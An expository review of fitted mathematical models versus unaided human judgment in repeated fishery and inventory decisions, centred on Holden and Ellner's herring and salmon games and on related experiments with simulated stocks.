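# Fitted models and unaided human judgment in repeated resource decisions

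## The repeated decision and the two ways of making it

A sequential resource decision is a repeated choice of how much to take from or add to a stock. Each choice, together with chance, determines the stock available for the next one. A fisheries agency sets a catch limit every year, a shop reorders goods every week, and a dam operator decides every day how much water to release. Managers make these decisions in two ways. Some fit a mathematical model to past data and take the action that would be best if the model were true. Others rely on experience and a look at recent figures. The second way is the usual one for wild populations. *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources* (Holden and Ellner, 2016) notes that managers rarely use dynamic models, although scientists have proposed many plans based on them.

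A fishery is a clear example of the task. At the start of the year the manager sees an estimate of the stock, in tons, and chooses a harvest. The fish that remain, known as the escapement, breed and grow into next year's stock. Weather, food and predators make the stock grow more in some years than in others, and this random variation is the process noise. Measurement error affects the estimate rather than the stock itself, as when a survey shows 5,100 tons but there are 5,000. Williams and Brown (2012), in *Adaptive Management*, a guide for the US Department of the Interior, add two more sources of uncertainty: a decision may not have the effect the manager intended, as when a fleet lands more than its quota, and people may not fully understand the processes that drive the stock. The payoff is the sum of all yearly profits, with later profits discounted. At a discount rate of 3 percent,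 $100 earned next year counts as about $97 today.

A repeated decision differs from a one-off forecast because it affects both the resource and the data available for later decisions. Someone who predicts tomorrow's rain cannot change it, and will find out whether it rained whatever they predicted. A manager who sets a high catch limit will have a smaller stock next year, and the next survey will show how that small stock regrows but not how a larger one would have. A bad policy can also look good for a while, since fishing down a stock brings large catches at first. Forecasting skill is therefore an unreliable guide to decision quality. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger 2022) gives simulated cases in which the model with more accurate forecasts led to poorer harvests.

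The number of possible plans also grows quickly. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) points out that N possible actions and T decisions give N^T plans. Ten possible catch limits over 21 years make 10^21 plans. For one important class of fisheries, however, a theorem reduces the search to finding a single number.

### The best harvest when the model is known

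The regrowth curve in many of these studies is the Beverton-Holt function:

R(S) = b1·S / (1 + b2·S)

Here S is the escapement and R(S) is the average stock one year later. The parameter b1 is the growth factor of a very small stock, and b2 determines how strongly crowding slows growth. With b1 = 2 and b2 = 0.0002, an escapement of 100 tons grows to about 196 tons. An escapement of 5,000 tons stays at 5,000, which is the level where an unfished stock settles.

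Suppose that the price of fish is constant, that catching them costs nothing, and that process noise multiplies regrowth by a random factor which averages one and does not depend on earlier years. Leaving one more ton in the water costs the manager one ton's revenue today. Next year it brings R'(S) extra tons on average, where R'(S) is the slope of the regrowth curve, and next year's revenue counts for 1/(1 + d) of today's, where d is the discount rate. Leaving the extra ton pays as long as the slope exceeds 1 + d. The best escapement is the one at which

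R'(S) = 1 + d

For the Beverton-Holt curve the slope is b1/(1 + b2·S)², which gives

S* = (√(b1/(1 + d)) − 1) / b2

It is less obvious why the same target should hold every year, whatever the stock happens to be. The reason appears when one adds up the discounted harvests and groups the terms by escapement. If X0 is the initial stock and S_t the escapement in year t, the expected total in tons is

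X0 + Σ [R(S_t)/(1 + d) − S_t] / (1 + d)^t

Each escapement appears in only one term, and the expression in square brackets is the same function every year, so the same S maximizes every term. A manager cannot leave more fish than there are, so when the stock is below S*, the best course is to take none. The formula is exact as long as even the worst year brings the stock back above the target. If bad years can push the stock below it, the best target is somewhat higher than S*, because the extra escapement guards against a shortfall.

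Under the resulting policy, the constant-escapement rule, managers harvest everything above a fixed stock level and nothing when the stock is below it. Reed (1979), in *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models*, proved that such a rule is optimal under process noise, and for a wider class of problems than the simple one above. Chen, Isik and Milz (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control*, restate his conditions. These allow fish to become more expensive to catch as they become scarce. The regrowth curve must not fall as escapement (the stock left after harvest) rises, and it must flatten. With harvesting costs, each additional ton left in the water must also, roughly speaking, be worth something, but less than the ton before it. The Beverton-Holt curve can meet all of these conditions.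 According to *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (2018), this proof has largely let fisheries managers skip the heavy computation that such problems otherwise need.

With b1 = 2, b2 = 0.0002 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the best escapement is about 1,967 tons. That grows to 2,824 tons in an average year, which allows a catch of about 856 tons. The catch varies a good deal because it changes by the full amount of every fluctuation in regrowth. If regrowth is 10 percent below average, the catch drops by a third, to 574 tons, and if it is 30 percent or more below average, the fishery closes for the year. A higher discount rate lowers the best escapement, to about 1,742 tons at 10 percent. *Optimal sustainable harvesting of populations in random environments* (2018) contains a proof of the same effect for a related class of models.

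Reed's result assumes that the manager knows the stock before fishing begins. Sethi, Costello and colleagues (2004), in *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty*, dropped that assumption and computed the best policy numerically. In their model, the regrowth, the survey and the execution of the quota could each be off by up to 10 percent or up to 50 percent. At 10 percent, constant escapement was as profitable as the best policy. When only regrowth was highly variable, it earned a profit of 500 over 50 years, against 502 for the best policy. With all three at 50 percent, it earned 306 against the best policy's 433, and the stock had a 57 percent chance of extinction within 50 years, against zero under the best policy. Researchers have disagreed about whether poor surveys should make a manager more cautious. Earlier approximations often favored larger harvests, but Boettiger and Memarzadeh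 (2017), in *The importance of measurement uncertainty in ecological management*, solved the problem more completely and found that the more cautious policy is usually best.

Inventory problems have the same structure in reverse, with the manager ordering up to a fixed level instead of harvesting down to one. Chen and colleagues give that level for a firm that pays for each unit it orders, holds or owes to waiting customers. If those costs are 1, 1 and 4 respectively, and next period's money is worth 90 percent of today's, the firm should stock enough to cover demand in 78 percent of periods.

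### The fitted-model rule

All of this assumes that the manager knows b1 and b2, but in practice the manager has to estimate them from data. A fitted-model rule estimates a model from past data, takes the action that is best under the estimates, and re-estimates the model as new data arrive. In Holden and Ellner's version, a computer starts with a short record of escapements and the stocks that followed. It picks the b1 and b2 that minimize the squared differences between the logarithms of the observed and predicted stocks. Logarithms suit the problem because they turn multiplicative noise into additive noise. The computer then puts the estimates into the formula for S*, harvests down to that level, observes the next stock, adds the new pair to the record and fits the curve again.

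A two-year record shows how chance affects the decision. Suppose the true curve is the one above, and an escapement of 1,000 tons grew to 1,667, the average for that escapement. The next escapement was 3,000 tons, but in a poor year the stock reached only 3,375 tons, 10 percent below the average of 3,750. The Beverton-Holt curve through these two points has b1 = 2.20 and b2 = 0.000317. One mildly bad year has made b2 almost 60 percent too high and lowered the computed target from 1,967 to 1,450 tons.

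Yet an escapement of 1,450 tons yields a steady catch of 798 tons, only 7 percent below the best. The same pattern appears when b2 alone is wrong and the manager never corrects it. The last column below gives the total of all future catches, discounted at 3 percent, starting from an unfished stock of 5,000 tons and without noise.

| Estimate of b2 | Escapement (tons) | Steady yearly catch (tons) | Discounted total, as share of the best |
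|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,967 | 856 | 100% |
| 25% too high | 1,574 | 820 | 97% |
| Three times too high | 656 | 504 | 67% |
| 25% too low | 2,623 | 818 | 94% |

Moderate errors reduce the payoff only slightly because it is nearly flat around its maximum at S*, where the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in escapement. A threefold overestimate of b2 reduces the yearly catch by about 40 percent. A threefold underestimate is worse because it raises the target to 5,902 tons, more than the unfished stock, so in an average year the manager never fishes. A fitted model can therefore do well with a rough estimate, as long as it avoids large errors. In Holden and Ellner's game, the estimate of b2 was still off by more than 25 percent after 21 turns in over 40 percent of cases, yet the fitted rule often earned more than the player.

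Some errors reduce the catch more than others, however. If the manager has b2 right but takes b1 to be 1.6 instead of 2, an error of only 20 percent, the steady catch drops by 13 percent.

### Learning by accident or on purpose

The rule just described is a case of passive optimization. Under it, managers act on current estimates and give no value to what they will learn from the action. *Four conservation challenges and a synthesis* describes the learning that still takes place as a useful by-product. Active experimentation means accepting a lower expected payoff now to get data that improve later decisions. *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* mentions the typical form, in which managers temporarily push a population away from its best level so that effects such as crowding become visible.

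In the two-year example, the manager with the faulty estimates harvests down to 1,450 tons and expects 2,181 tons the next year. The true average is 2,248 tons. Ordinary process noise easily hides this 3 percent gap, so the mistake may go unnoticed for years. If the manager instead closes the fishery and leaves all 3,375 tons, the faulty curve predicts 3,579 tons, while the true average is 4,030. This 13 percent gap is much easier to notice. By the manager's own estimates, however, the closure reduces the discounted catch by about 570 tons. Whether the information justifies that loss depends on how many years of fishing lie ahead and how noisy they are.

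Formally, a passive manager values next year's stock using today's beliefs about the model, while an active manager uses the beliefs that next year's data will produce. *Frequencies of decision making and monitoring in adaptive resource management* expresses this by making the value of a policy depend on both the state of the resource and the probabilities of the competing models. The calculation quickly becomes very large. Holden and Ellner considered it infeasible for their game, in which harvests and stocks can take any value and both the noise and the growth parameters are unknown. Most applied work therefore uses passive optimization, so when a fitted model is compared with a person, the model usually does not experiment.

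### Unaided judgment

Unaided judgment means decisions made from experience and displayed data, without a model or computed advice. In a typical experiment, the participant looks at graphs of past harvests, stocks and profits, enters a harvest, sees the result, and adjusts the next one. Most people settle into a pattern without writing down an equation. They may take the same amount every year, a fixed share of the stock, or whatever exceeds a certain reserve. Boettiger describes an even simpler habit of raising the harvest a little when the stock has gone up and lowering it a little otherwise. He regards this as suboptimal but robust, since it works tolerably for many different regrowth curves.

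A fixed share can come very near the optimum in calm conditions. In the example above, a manager who takes 30 percent of the stock every year ends up with the same average catch as one who follows the constant-escapement rule. But after a bad year that leaves 2,000 tons in the water, the fixed share means a catch of about 600 tons, while constant escapement allows 33. Professional managers also use fixed shares. According to Montealegre-Mora and colleagues, most US fisheries use some version of one, and escapement targets are less common outside salmon fisheries, partly because they require closures.

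Human judgment could outperform a fitted model for several good reasons. People can notice that a system has changed and drop their earlier assumptions, whereas a computer keeps fitting the curve it was given. They can try an unusual harvest out of curiosity, which is active experimentation without the mathematics. In real fisheries and firms, they may also have private information, relevant facts that the model lacks, such as news of a disease outbreak. But the assumptions behind their decisions are often unstated and may be just as wrong as a model's. Williams and Brown (2013), in a later article on *Adaptive Management*, describe "seat-of-the-pants" management as a mixture of anecdote, unclear goals and inadequate monitoring. Laboratory participants work under better conditions, with a stated goal and a precise display of the stock, but they have no private information and seldom much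 experience. Laboratory results can therefore overstate or understate how well professional managers would perform.

### How a model can be wrong

A poor estimate of b2 is an error within a correct model. A misspecified model, by contrast, has equations, variables or an objective that differ from those of the real system, and more data of the same kind may not fix this.

The mildest case is often a wrong curve, as when an analyst fits a logistic or a Ricker function (two other standard regrowth curves) to a stock that follows Beverton-Holt. The decision depends mainly on where the curve places the best escapement. Boettiger shows that, without discounting and with little noise, all curves whose growth peaks at the same stock size lead to the same policy, however bad their forecasts are at other stock sizes. Sethi and colleagues likewise found that their best policy hardly changed between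 three common curves, but this evidence is limited because they solved each problem using the true parameters. A manager who fits the wrong curve to a few years of noisy data could still put the peak in the wrong place.

Missing variables can do more harm. A model may add young and adult fish together although only the adults breed, or leave out a predator that competes with the fleet. The right harvest can then be quite different for the same total stock, and the manager cannot find it by adjusting b1 and b2.

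A model may also describe nature correctly but be used to optimize the wrong objective. *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (Gimenez, Keller and Milleret, 2026) uses the annual limit on wolf removals in France as an example. The payoff is a net benefit for each wolf removed, minus a penalty weight times the probability that the population falls below a critical size. With a weight of 100, a 50 percent risk reduces the payoff by 50 units; with a weight of zero, it has no effect. Wolf counts can inform the probability, but they cannot determine the weight, which depends on what the decision-makers care about. Similarly, a rule that maximizes the discounted catch may be unacceptable to an agency that cannot close a fishery without warning. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by telling participants exactly how they will earn points.

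### Keeping score

Researchers compare the two ways of deciding by three measures. One is the payoff as a percentage of the perfect-information benchmark, which is the payoff of the best rule when the true model and its parameters are known. This percentage shows how much room for improvement is left. A lucky player can exceed 100 percent, because the benchmark rule is best on average and not in every run. Even a very poor decision can score above zero. In the fishery above, a manager who catches all 5,000 tons in the first year and destroys the stock still gets 16 percent of the best discounted total.

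The head-to-head win rate is the proportion of cases in which one method earns more than the other, ideally when both face the same random events. It is easy to understand but ignores the size of each win. The worst outcome matters most when a collapse cannot be reversed.

These measures can rank the same policies differently. Suppose that in ten fisheries a fitted model earns 90 percent of the benchmark nine times and 5 percent once, while a cautious manager earns 80 percent every time. The model does better in nine of the ten fisheries and has a slightly higher average, 81.5 percent, but it ruins the tenth. Similarly, in Holden and Ellner's game, a model that ignored the age of the fish beat most players but also produced the worst results. Sethi and colleagues found a similar conflict without human players. When errors of all kinds were large, always leaving three quarters of the maximum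 stock unharvested earned slightly less than the most profitable constant escapement (299 against 306) but reduced the risk of extinction from 57 to 43 percent. Which of these policies is better depends on how much profit an agency would give up to avoid a collapse.

The choice of measure also depends on the kind of evidence. Researchers know the true equations only in a simulated system, so they can calculate the benchmark only there. This is the main advantage of laboratory games with fish stocks, pastures and warehouses, and of the proofs and computer simulations that test rules without human players. Statistical rules fitted to managers' own past decisions help researchers distinguish bad judgment from inconsistency. Field experiments, in which only some managers are allowed to override a recommendation, include professional experience and private information, but researchers can use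 them only to compare one practice with another. Records of models in regular use cover the longest periods and the highest stakes, but researchers can rarely tell from them what would have happened without the model.

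## A fishery game in which students and fitted models met the same random events

In a real fishery, nobody can test how a different policy would have done in the same years. Holden and Ellner solved this problem with an online game that recorded every random event, so they could later run a fitted model through the same years a student had faced. Holden, an applied mathematician, explained his motive in Pacific Standard's *Sometimes, Even Bad Models Make Better Decisions Than People*. He had developed models to advise on invasive species, crop pests and fisheries, but because every model simplifies, he had begun to doubt whether his helped managers at all.

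The preprint contains the full results. The published version, *Human judgment vs. quantitative models for the management of ecological resources* (2016), adds an analysis of how the students improved during the game, revises the discussion and makes minor corrections. The main results in the two abstracts agree, but the published abstract replaces "humans" with "students" in several places, which describes the participants more accurately.

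### The herring game

The players were 198 students. Most took one of two undergraduate courses, Environmental Conservation at Cornell University or Principles of Biology at Ithaca College, and the rest attended a graduate colloquium at Cornell. In 2014, they played on their laptops in class. Before they started, Holden read out the main points of the directions: the stock cannot grow beyond a certain size, chance affects its growth, the survey is slightly inaccurate, and the score is the discounted profit.

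Each student played a practice game of eight turns and then a scored game of 21. On each turn, the student chose one year's harvest while viewing graphs of the past. The practice game opened with the same three example harvests for everyone, shown with their outcomes without noise, to give students an idea of sensible amounts. The practice turns served as the fishery's history for the student and for the models that Holden and Ellner fitted afterwards.

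In the game, the stock followed a Beverton-Holt curve with b1 = 2.1 and an unfished level of 5,400 tons. Each year, the game multiplied regrowth by a random factor that averaged one. The experimenters randomly assigned each student a standard deviation for this factor between 0 and 0.25. At 0, the stock grew exactly along the curve, while at 0.25, growth was at least 24 percent below average in about one year in six. A second random factor, with a standard deviation of 0.025, made the displayed stock differ slightly from the true one.

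Every ton earned $10,000, discounted at 3 percent a year. After the last turn, students also received credit for the fish still in the water, as if a fleet had caught them all. Without that bonus, the best final move would have been to catch every remaining fish. A leaderboard showed the initials and scores of the top players, but scores did not count toward a grade and nobody earned real money.

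The best rule for this fishery, given the true parameters, leaves 2,049 tons of fish in the water every year. The formula in the previous section gives about 2,100 tons for the parameters in the preprint, a difference too small to affect profits noticeably. In an average year, the best rule allows a catch of about 990 tons, worth $9.9 million.

### Replaying a student's years

Each year, the game multiplies the fish stock by a random factor, so Holden and Ellner could apply the factors a student faced to any other policy. For example, if the factor for the fifth year was 0.8 and the student left 1,500 tons of fish, the stock would grow to about 1,930 tons instead of the average 2,410. If a fitted model left 2,100 tons, the same factor would give 2,470 tons instead of 3,090. The two stocks would differ only because the decisions differed.

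The fitted-model rule worked as described in the previous section, and its first data came from the practice game. Holden and Ellner ran it with the correct Beverton-Holt curve and with two incorrect curves, the logistic and the Ricker. The incorrect curves differ from the true one mainly at large stock sizes. In a Beverton-Holt population, more parents always produce at least slightly more fish, whereas in the other two, the number of fish produced falls when there are very many parents.

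The students earned 65.4 percent of the perfect-information benchmark on average, and only 11 percent of them earned more than 90 percent of it. The best student reached just over 95 percent and the worst 7.2 percent. Most students earned less than each of the three fitted models on the same random events, including the two models with the wrong curve.

The students' practice scores were the best predictor of how well they did, explaining 28 percent of the variation in scores. Neither field of study nor level of education had a significant effect. Students in the Cornell conservation course did somewhat better than those at Ithaca, and so did the five students considering a career in fisheries management, but course and career interest together explained only 4 percent of the variation.

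Process noise did not have a significant effect either. Students apparently had trouble finding a good harvest even when the stock responded almost exactly as the curve predicted. If they had done poorly mainly because chance hid the effects of their decisions, those with a nearly noiseless fishery should have come much closer to the benchmark.

### How the students fished

Holden and Ellner fitted three simple rules to each student's harvests and chose the one with the smallest squared error. The rules were to take the same amount every year, to take a constant proportion of the stock, or to take everything above a constant escapement, which is the amount of fish left unharvested. Suppose a student has been catching 1,000 tons from a stock of 3,000, and a bad year reduces the stock to 2,400. The student would still catch 1,000 tons under the constant-amount rule, but 800 under the constant-proportion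 rule and 400 under the constant-escapement rule.

By this test, 129 students harvested a constant proportion of the stock, 39 harvested a constant amount, and 30 left a constant escapement, which is the optimal kind of rule. All five students interested in a fisheries career took a constant proportion. Of the two students who had worked in fisheries management, one took a constant proportion and the other a constant amount.

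These classes are rough. Every student had to fall into one of the three, even a student who followed no rule. In a game with little noise, the stock soon settles and the three rules prescribe almost the same harvest, so the classification depends on a few early turns. Many students repeated their last entry. On average they typed only 10 different amounts in 21 turns.

The students probably lost less through their choice of rule than through the level at which they applied it. As the previous section showed, a fixed proportion can come very close to the optimum in calm conditions, but only if the proportion is right. The table shows the outcomes of different proportions in the herring fishery if there is no noise and the manager never changes the proportion.

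| Share of the stock taken each year | Stock before fishing (tons) | Yearly catch (tons) | Share of the largest steady catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,855 | 485 | 49% |
| 20% | 4,173 | 835 | 84% |
| 30% | 3,296 | 989 | almost 100% |
| 40% | 2,127 | 851 | 86% |
| 50% | 491 | 245 | 25% |

If a student catches more than 52 percent of the stock each year, it dwindles to nothing. Raising the share from 30 to 40 percent does little harm, but raising it to 50 percent destroys most of the fishery, and the damage takes time to appear. A student who starts with 3,000 tons and takes half every year catches 1,500, 1,206 and 1,017 tons in the first three years, each more than the best rule yields in an average year. The catch doesn't fall below that average until the fourth year, when it is 884 tons. By then the stock has shrunk considerably, and three years of high profits on the graph give the student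 a reason to continue.

As a group, the students tended toward neither overfishing nor underfishing. Judged by their median escapement, 45 percent left too few fish in the water and 55 percent left too many, a split that could easily be due to chance with 198 players. The balance remained when Holden and Ellner excluded students close to the optimum, even with a generous definition of "close".

The kind of rule students used did affect whether they overfished or underfished. Students who took a constant amount nearly always underfished, because nobody can keep taking too much for long. With a catch of 800 tons a year and no noise, the remaining stock settles at about 3,470 tons. But if a run of bad years pushes it below about 1,130 tons, regrowth can no longer replace the catch, and the student has to give up the constant amount or lose the stock. Students with a constant escapement were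 more likely to overfish, because they had found the optimal form of policy but didn't know where to set the target.

### Why poor estimates were usually good enough

The fitted models beat the students without learning the fishery well. Their estimates of b1 and b2 improved with time, but those of b2 were worse and often still more than 25 percent off at the end.

They sufficed partly because the payoff curve is flat near its peak. In the herring fishery without noise, any fixed escapement between about 1,110 and 3,500 tons brings at least 80 percent of the largest steady catch. The target can therefore be 45 percent too low or 70 percent too high before the yearly catch drops by a fifth. Real fisheries seem to tolerate similar errors. Hilborn (2010), in *Pretty Good Yield and exploited fishes*, found that fisheries generally produce at least 80 percent of the maximum sustainable catch when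 the stock is anywhere between 20 and 50 percent of its unfished size. This range depends mainly on how strongly reproduction picks up when a stock becomes thin, and for most species that response is strong. Growth rate, lifespan and age at maturity hardly affect it.

The errors in the two parameters also partly cancel. A fitted curve has to pass near the data, so if it flattens too early, it usually also rises too steeply at the start. In the two-year example of the previous section, one bad year made b2 almost 60 percent too high. That alone would have lowered the target from 1,967 tons to about 1,240. But the same bad year also made b1 about 10 percent too high, which raised the target to 1,450 tons.

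Finally, the average to beat was only 65 percent, so a rule with a mediocre target did well as long as it applied the target consistently and reduced the catch after a bad year. The logistic and Ricker curves also did well, although they were wrong about how a very large stock regrows. A curve of the wrong type can still fit the data closely near the best escapement, where accuracy matters.

### When the fitted herring model failed

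The fitted Beverton-Holt model did badly when process noise was high and the student had also left similar amounts of fish in the water on every practice turn. If a student always left about 2,500 tons, the data show how 2,500 tons regrow but hardly anything about 1,000 or 4,000, so very different curves can pass through the cluster of points. Even small differences in escapement reveal the slope of the true curve when noise is low, but when it is high, chance largely determines which curve fits best. The rule can then perpetuate the problem, since harvesting down to a nearly fixed target produces more data of the same kind.

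In nearly all of these failures the models overfished, whereas the students erred in both directions. The models' errors were one-sided partly because fishing too little reduces the catch less than overfishing does. In the noiseless herring fishery, a stock target 50 percent too low reduces the steady catch by about 23 percent, while one 50 percent too high reduces it by only 9 percent. An overcautious target therefore seldom shows up as a failure. It also tends to correct itself, because the stock grows to sizes that the earlier data did not cover, and the next estimates take them into account.

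Holden and Ellner see a parallel with real fisheries. Many stocks have been overfished for as long as records exist, so the data may cover only small stock sizes. A model fitted to these data can wrongly estimate how much a larger stock would produce and recommend continued overfishing. Holden and Ellner conclude that active experimentation may be worthwhile in such cases, but they did not test this in the game, where all the fitted models used passive optimization.

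Still, the fitted Beverton-Holt model had bad games less often than the students did, and none were as bad as the students' worst. A manager of the herring fishery who cared only about avoiding disaster would have had no reason to prefer unaided judgment, as long as the model at least had the right variables.

### The salmon game

After the herring game, the students managed a fishery in which the age of the fish mattered. Holden and Ellner based it on the coho salmon, which spends its first year in the river, matures at sea in its second, and returns in its third to spawn and die. Students could see and catch immature two-year-olds and adult three-year-olds, and they entered a separate harvest for each. They could not see the youngest fish. Because all salmon in the game spawned at three, the fishery had three separate lines of fish that took turns breeding.

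The researchers gave the salmon the same growth rate as the herring, a little over ninefold in three years for a small stock, so that differences in scores would reflect age structure rather than growth rates. The best rule is to leave the immature fish alone and harvest the adults down to 556 tons. Leaving the immature fish alone is better because, although only 54 percent survive the year on average, each survivor grows from 3.1 to 8 pounds, so a ton of immature fish becomes about 1.4 tons of adults. Even after discounting, waiting a year increases the value of the catch by more than a third.

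Holden and Ellner fitted two models to this fishery. One had the correct age structure, so they only had to estimate its parameters. The other treated immature and adult fish as a single stock, with a Beverton-Holt curve fitted to the total and both ages harvested in proportion to their biomass. The table gives each score as a share of the perfect-information benchmark.

| Who or what set the harvest | Average | Lowest game |
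|---|---|---|
| Students | 63.6% | 11.8% |
| Fitted model with age structure | 98.4% | 78.9% |
| Fitted model without age structure | 72.3% | below the lowest student |

On average, the students did about as well as they had with the herring, but their scores varied less. The best student scored 84.3 percent, compared with more than 95 percent in the herring game, and the lowest score was somewhat higher than before. The three separate lines of fish gave some protection against blunders, because a student who ruined one could learn from it and still had two others.

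Most students caught more immature fish than adults, although the best policy takes no immature fish. Yet their scores depended mainly on their total catch and much less on which age they targeted. As with the herring, the level of fishing was the larger problem.

The fitted model with age structure came very close to the benchmark, closer than the fitted Beverton-Holt model had come in the herring game. Even its worst game was far better than the median student's. The salmon fishery is more complicated and its youngest fish are invisible, but the students had varied their adult escapements more in the practice game, which gave the computer better data. The computer could also estimate the survival and growth of immature fish as a single number, separately from reproduction, and this estimate was always accurate enough for the model to target the right age. How well a model could be fitted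 here depended more on the variety in past decisions than on the number of parts in the model.

### The model that ignored age

The model without age structure had errors that better estimates could not fix. Its harvests took immature fish that would have been worth more a year later. It treated the immature fish left in the sea as if they could breed at once. It also related each year's total to the previous year's, although each year's immature fish descend from the adults that spawned two years earlier.

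Even so, only 58 of the 172 students in the salmon results (34 percent) earned more than this model did on the same random events, and its average profit was about 14 percent higher than the students' average. When the model failed, however, it left so few fish that the stock crashed, and in those games it earned less than the worst student. These crashes are the main exception to the models' good record.

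Pacific Standard overstated how well the simplified model, which ignored age, performed. It reported that the model earned 78.9 percent of the maximum, but that was the correct age-structured model's result in its worst game. The simplified model averaged 72.3 percent. The article also quotes Holden as saying that models did better than people on average even when they were "completely wrong". That description fits the simplified model, but the logistic and Ricker curves in the herring game were much less wrong, because they had the right variable, objective and kind of policy.

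Holden suggested to the magazine that models may help because they force managers to make their assumptions clear. That may be true in an agency, where people discuss a model before they use it, but it cannot explain the results of the game, in which no one examined the assumptions and the computer carried out every recommendation. The fitted rules in the game had consistency, a policy of the right form, and a formula that turned the data into a target.

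Holden and Ellner recommend wider use of models, with people stepping in when a model's recommendation seems risky. Their results make this appealing, because the age-blind model's worst outcomes came from very low escapements, which a manager could notice and refuse. But no student saw a model's recommendation, so the game provides no evidence on whether people would stop dangerous harvests without also interfering with good ones.

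### Which side the design favored

Several features of the game put the students at a disadvantage. They had no money or grades at stake, so some may not have tried very hard, and the many repeated entries could reflect a lack of interest as well as poor judgment. The leaderboard gave some incentive, but because it rewarded the single best score in the class, it may have tempted some students to gamble.

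The students also had only one scored game. The researchers left out later games because the students were by then free to cooperate and experiment. A single game probably understates what people can learn from repeated play, but it is more realistic than it sounds. The eight practice turns and 21 scored ones make 29 annual decisions, about as many as a fishery manager makes in a career, and real managers can't start again with a fresh stock.

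The precise survey favored the models. Its error of 2.5 percent is far smaller than fisheries scientists usually face. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) examined 17 well-studied stocks off the West Coast of the United States. Estimates of current stock size had a typical error of 18 percent, judged by the statistics of a single assessment, but varied by 37 percent between successive assessments of the same stock. For Pacific whiting, one of the stocks with the most data, 15 assessments gave estimates of the 1985 spawning stock that ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tons.

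Worldwide figures for catch advice vary even more. Bi, Collier and Mann (2022), in *How consistent is the advice from stock assessments*, examined how much the overfishing limit varied between assessments. This limit is the yearly catch above which fishing counts as overfishing, and US managers derive the permitted catch from it. The variation ranged from 17 percent for European stocks outside the EU to 107 percent for open-water stocks in the Pacific.

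Errors of this size matter because every fitted model in the game harvested down to a constant escapement. The game combined considerable process noise with an almost perfect survey, and Sethi and colleagues found constant escapement to be nearly optimal under those conditions. When they instead let the survey be off by up to 50 percent and kept the other errors small, the best constant-escapement rule earned 417, against 439 for the best policy. Once the measured stock was large enough to fish, the best policy left about 30 percent of each additional measured ton in the water instead of aiming for a fixed target. This is closer to the proportional harvesting that most of the students practiced. Poor surveys would also have made the data used to fit the models less accurate. The students would have seen the same surveys, so their scores might have dropped as well, and we can't tell from the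 game whose scores would have dropped more.

The models also benefited from the fishery's stability. The true curve never changed during a game, so old data remained as useful as new data. Many real stocks behave differently. *Extended fisheries recovery timelines in a changing environment* reports that 68 percent of stocks showed significant lasting shifts in productivity, with good or bad growth persisting for years. In the Gulf of St. Lawrence, the cod stock collapsed in the early 1990s after its growth had turned negative while catches remained high. According to *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries*, stock assessments do not yet widely account for such abrupt changes.

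A rule that fits one fixed curve to all years reacts slowly to a change of this kind because the old data still influence its estimates. The game did not test whether students could adapt faster, though their habit of repeating the last harvest gives little reason to think they would have.

The initial data also put the models at a disadvantage. The data came from the students' practice games, so a student who harvested about the same amount each year left the model with a poor record. An analyst who could plan the practice turns would have varied the harvests. Whether this handicap was realistic depends on the fishery, since many real records are just as uniform but much longer than eight years.

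The fitting method was also basic. The computer used only the game's data and kept the best-fitting estimates, while a professional analyst would also consult studies of similar stocks. Those studies could have ruled out absurd curves, although they might have introduced a small error, since the published growth factors for herring that the researchers consulted range from 1.4 to 1.8, below the game's 2.1. An analyst could also have compared several models, with and without age structure, and given more weight to those that predicted better. Holden and Ellner regard their age-blind model as a worst case because it represents a manager who never considers a model close to the truth.

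The selection of players may have helped the students slightly. The researchers used the practice game to identify people who had not understood the directions, and one published data file has a name ending in "noDepletePractice", which suggests that they removed students who had exhausted the stock in practice. Excluding them would raise the human average. It would probably help the models too, since a practice fishery that collapses leaves very little data for fitting a curve.

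The largest uncertainty is how experienced managers would have played. Only two of the 198 students had ever worked in fisheries management, too few to compare with the rest. The five with a career interest earned significantly more than students without one, but the difference was no longer significant when Holden and Ellner added the two experienced students to that group. Professional managers might have avoided the worst harvests, or they might have applied habits learned from fish stocks that grow differently. Only experiments with fisheries professionals can show which is more likely.

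## Other experiments with people managing simulated fish stocks and reindeer pastures

At least one earlier experiment did draw on people from the industry. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) asked 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, to manage the same simulated, previously unfished stock. Economists often blame overfishing on shared access, because competitors can catch any fish a crew leaves in the water. Moxnes ruled this out by giving each participant sole ownership. Participants still overinvested, on average building 60 percent too much fishing capacity and holding the stock 15 percent below its optimum. The payoff usually changes little near the best stock size, so most of the loss probably came from the excess boats rather than the smaller stock.

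Moxnes thinks the likely explanation is misperception of feedback, meaning that people fail to foresee how their decisions will later affect them through the system they manage. Sterman had found the same problem in an experiment on ordering stock.

So people who work in fisheries can make large errors too. Moxnes compared the participants with the best policy for the true equations, so the results don't show whether a fitted model would have done better. A fitted model also falls short of that standard. Most of the experiments below use the same standard. In the one that used a fitted model instead, unaided students did about as well as the model.

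### Cod and capelin quotas

For the working paper *Do models improve fishery management?* (1998), Brekke and Moxnes asked 64 students in Bergen and Oslo to manage simulated Barents Sea stocks of cod and capelin, a small fish that cod eat. They gave a fuller account in a report, *Do Numerical Simulation and Optimization Results Improve Management?* (2000), and then in a journal article of the same title (2003). The main figures are the same in the working paper and the report, but some of the explanations differ.

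Each student set two quotas a year for 25 years, using stock estimates that contained random errors. The score was the discounted profit plus the value of the fish left at the end, minus a social cost for unemployed fishers. Students earned between 38 and 380 kroner, or about half to five times a normal hourly student wage.

Some students saw advice from an optimization model. Brekke and Moxnes had estimated its parameters from data that the simulated fishery produced, and then computed the best policy for the estimated model. The advice gave target escapements of 7 million tons for capelin and between 0.8 and 1.35 million tons for cod, depending on the amount of capelin. This model stayed the same throughout, whereas the fitted models in Holden and Ellner's game were re-estimated each year.

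Other students saw four-year forecasts from a more detailed biological model, which tracked the age of the fish but treated each species separately. The forecasts showed what would happen if the fleet took 15 or 30 percent of the cod and 40 or 80 percent of the capelin each year, but did not include a recommendation. A third group had both tools and a fourth had neither.

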